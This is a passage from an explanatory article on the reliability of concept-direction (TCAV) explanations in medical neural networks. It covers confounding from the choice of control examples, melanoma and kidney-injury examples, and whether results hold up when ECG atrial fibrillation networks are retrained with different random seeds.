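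They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not mention colour. When colour and shape were unrelated, only stripes and triangles scored high at several layers. When only triangles could be red, red also scored high. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red. This is likely but not certain. Because every red object in that version is a triangle, a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes.

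Some or all of the entanglement may also have come from the examples used to define red, rather than from the network. Those examples followed the same rules as the training images, so in the second version they must all have been red triangles. Comparing them with random images would give a direction that includes "triangle" even if the network represented the two concepts separately.

An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with infection and kidney injury. Suppose that infection raises one unit by 1 and AKI raises another by 1, and that the predicted risk depends only on the AKI unit. One patient in five is infected. AKI occurs in 60% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so 60% of AKI patients are infected, compared with 10% of patients without AKI. With the difference of means, the directions are

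$$\text{infection: } (1,\ 0.6 - 0.1) = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad \text{AKI: } (0.6 - 0.1,\ 1) = (0.5,\ 1)$$

The infection and AKI directions have a cosine of 0.8, although the network represents the two concepts in separate units. A step along the infection direction raises the predicted risk only because of its AKI component, but the analyst reports that infection influences the model. If the analyst chooses controls with the same share of AKI as the infected patients, the infection direction becomes $(1, 0)$ and the effect disappears.

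The result would be different if the network itself had linked the two, so that infection raised both units even in patients with healthy kidneys. Balanced controls would then leave the direction at $(1, 1)$, and the predicted risk would still rise along it. This finding would be correct, because the network assigns a higher risk to infected patients.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the cosines between directions match what an expert expects. They tried this on a network that detects melanoma, using concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random controls, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. With controls that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%, but opposite concepts then often had the most similar directions. For example, the direction for regular vessels was closer to the one for irregular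 vessels than to any other.

The likely reason is that opposite concepts shared controls. If the means of two concept groups and one control group form an equilateral triangle, the two concept directions have a cosine of 0.5, even if the concepts have nothing in common. This could also explain any resemblance between the NSAID and antibiotics directions in the AKI study, since both use AKI patients who did not receive the drug as controls.

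Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the melanoma network's TCAV scores for medical concepts could not be interpreted, because the directions did not seem to represent those concepts. Many of the network's scores had looked convincing because they agreed across layers and irregular features raised the output for cancer, as a dermatologist would expect.

### Retraining the network

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different networks, which may predict equally well for different reasons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined this problem in an earlier recurrent network for AKI. Doctors had asked whether the network's learned associations agreed with physiology, and the paper argues that the data leave the answer ambiguous.

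In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested whether results from concept directions stay the same after retraining. Their network detects atrial fibrillation (AF), a disorder in which the heart beats irregularly. They used 84 continuous ECG recordings, each about a day long, cut into ten-second windows. The network had a ROC AUC of 0.976 on patients who were not in the training data.

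They defined three concepts from the labels in the database: irregular spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and how close a window is to a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at three depths. For each of the nine combinations, they drew up to 300 concept windows and 300 comparison windows, fitted a direction by logistic regression and calculated a TCAV score. They did this 200 times and compared the scores with those from randomly labelled windows, using a permutation test corrected for nine comparisons. Eight of the nine results were significant.

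AF was an obvious confound in these results because it makes the heartbeat irregular, so a direction for "irregular" might simply separate AF from other rhythms. Jennah and colleagues therefore rebuilt every direction from windows without AF. Six results kept their sign and significance, one reversed, one became significant and one lost significance. The researchers do not claim that the new directions are always the right ones, because removing the AF windows also changes the population that the directions describe.

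They then trained four more networks, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In the table, "+" means a step along the direction raises the output for AF, "−" means the step lowers it, and "n.s." means not significant. The last two columns use directions built without AF windows.

| Concept and depth | Original network, all windows | Original network, no AF windows | All five networks |
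|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing, early | + | + | 5 + |
| Irregular timing, middle | − | − | 2 +, 2 −, 1 n.s. |
| Irregular timing, final | − | + | 3 +, 2 n.s. |
| Ectopic beats, early | + | + | 5 + |
| Ectopic beats, middle | − | − | 3 +, 2 − |
| Ectopic beats, final | n.s. | + | 4 +, 1 n.s. |
| Rhythm change, early | + | + | 2 +, 3 − |
| Rhythm change, middle | + | n.s. | 4 −, 1 n.s. |
| Rhythm change, final | − | − | 2 +, 2 −, 1 n.s. |

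Four of the nine results reversed in at least one retrained network. One of these, rhythm change at the final depth, had been strongly negative in the original network and had survived the confound control.

### Checking the count

By their stated rule, Jennah and colleagues have two replications, three inconclusive results and four reversals, but they report three replications and two inconclusive results. Under that rule, a result replicates only if it is significant in the original network and significant with the same sign in all four others. They counted rhythm change at the middle depth as a replication, although it was not significant in the original network.

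The four retrained networks agree on that result, and the original network leans the same way, so the result is more stable than its corrected label suggests. Testing only one network could have missed it, because the original network gave a significant positive result with all windows included, the opposite of what the four retrained networks showed without AF windows.

The paper makes a smaller mistake by implying that only one combination had three retrained networks with significant results opposite to the original. Its results show two: ectopic beats at the middle depth and rhythm change at the early depth. If a reversal required three such networks, two of the four reversals would remain.

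### How much the study can show

The table gives only signs, and a reversal of sign can be small. If the 200 scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the language model above, an average of 0.53 would differ significantly from a random average of 0.50. If a second network then averaged 0.47, the sign would reverse even though neither network responded much to the concept. Publishing the scores of all five networks would show how large any reversals were.

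After the final depth, the network only averages over time and applies a classification head. If that head is a single weighted sum, each direction's TCAV score at that depth can again only be 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers.

Logistic regression may also cause some of the reversals, because the signs of its weights can depend on correlations between units, which differ between networks. Repeating the analysis with the difference of means would show whether the networks really use the concepts in opposite ways. Jennah and colleagues give the ROC AUC of only one network, so the networks that disagreed may have been worse at detecting AF.

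The study covers one network design, 84 recordings and five seeds. It offers evidence that reversals can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Five networks are too few to confirm even the stable results. Even if all five agree, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of future networks that would disagree is 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 networks, all in agreement.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) found more stability in image networks trained to recognise birds. Changing the seed changed the concepts the networks learned, but the average similarity was still about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for networks with different earlier training. However, the networks with different seeds started from the same pretrained weights and changed only in a final round of training, whereas each heart network had its own random starting weights.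 The study also compared concepts that an algorithm had found in the activations, and their similarity is little evidence of whether they raise or lower the output.

The AF study is still a reason for caution about the other clinical results, because the EEG study by Brenner and colleagues and the ECG study by Lee, Jang and colleagues each tested only one trained network. How much this matters depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know whether its own AKI model responds to infection, the result needs to be stable in that model, and a reversal in another network would not make it wrong. A researcher who claims that models trained on such records learn to use infection needs to show it in several networks. If the hospital retrains its model on new patients, it needs to run the test again, because retraining produces a new network.
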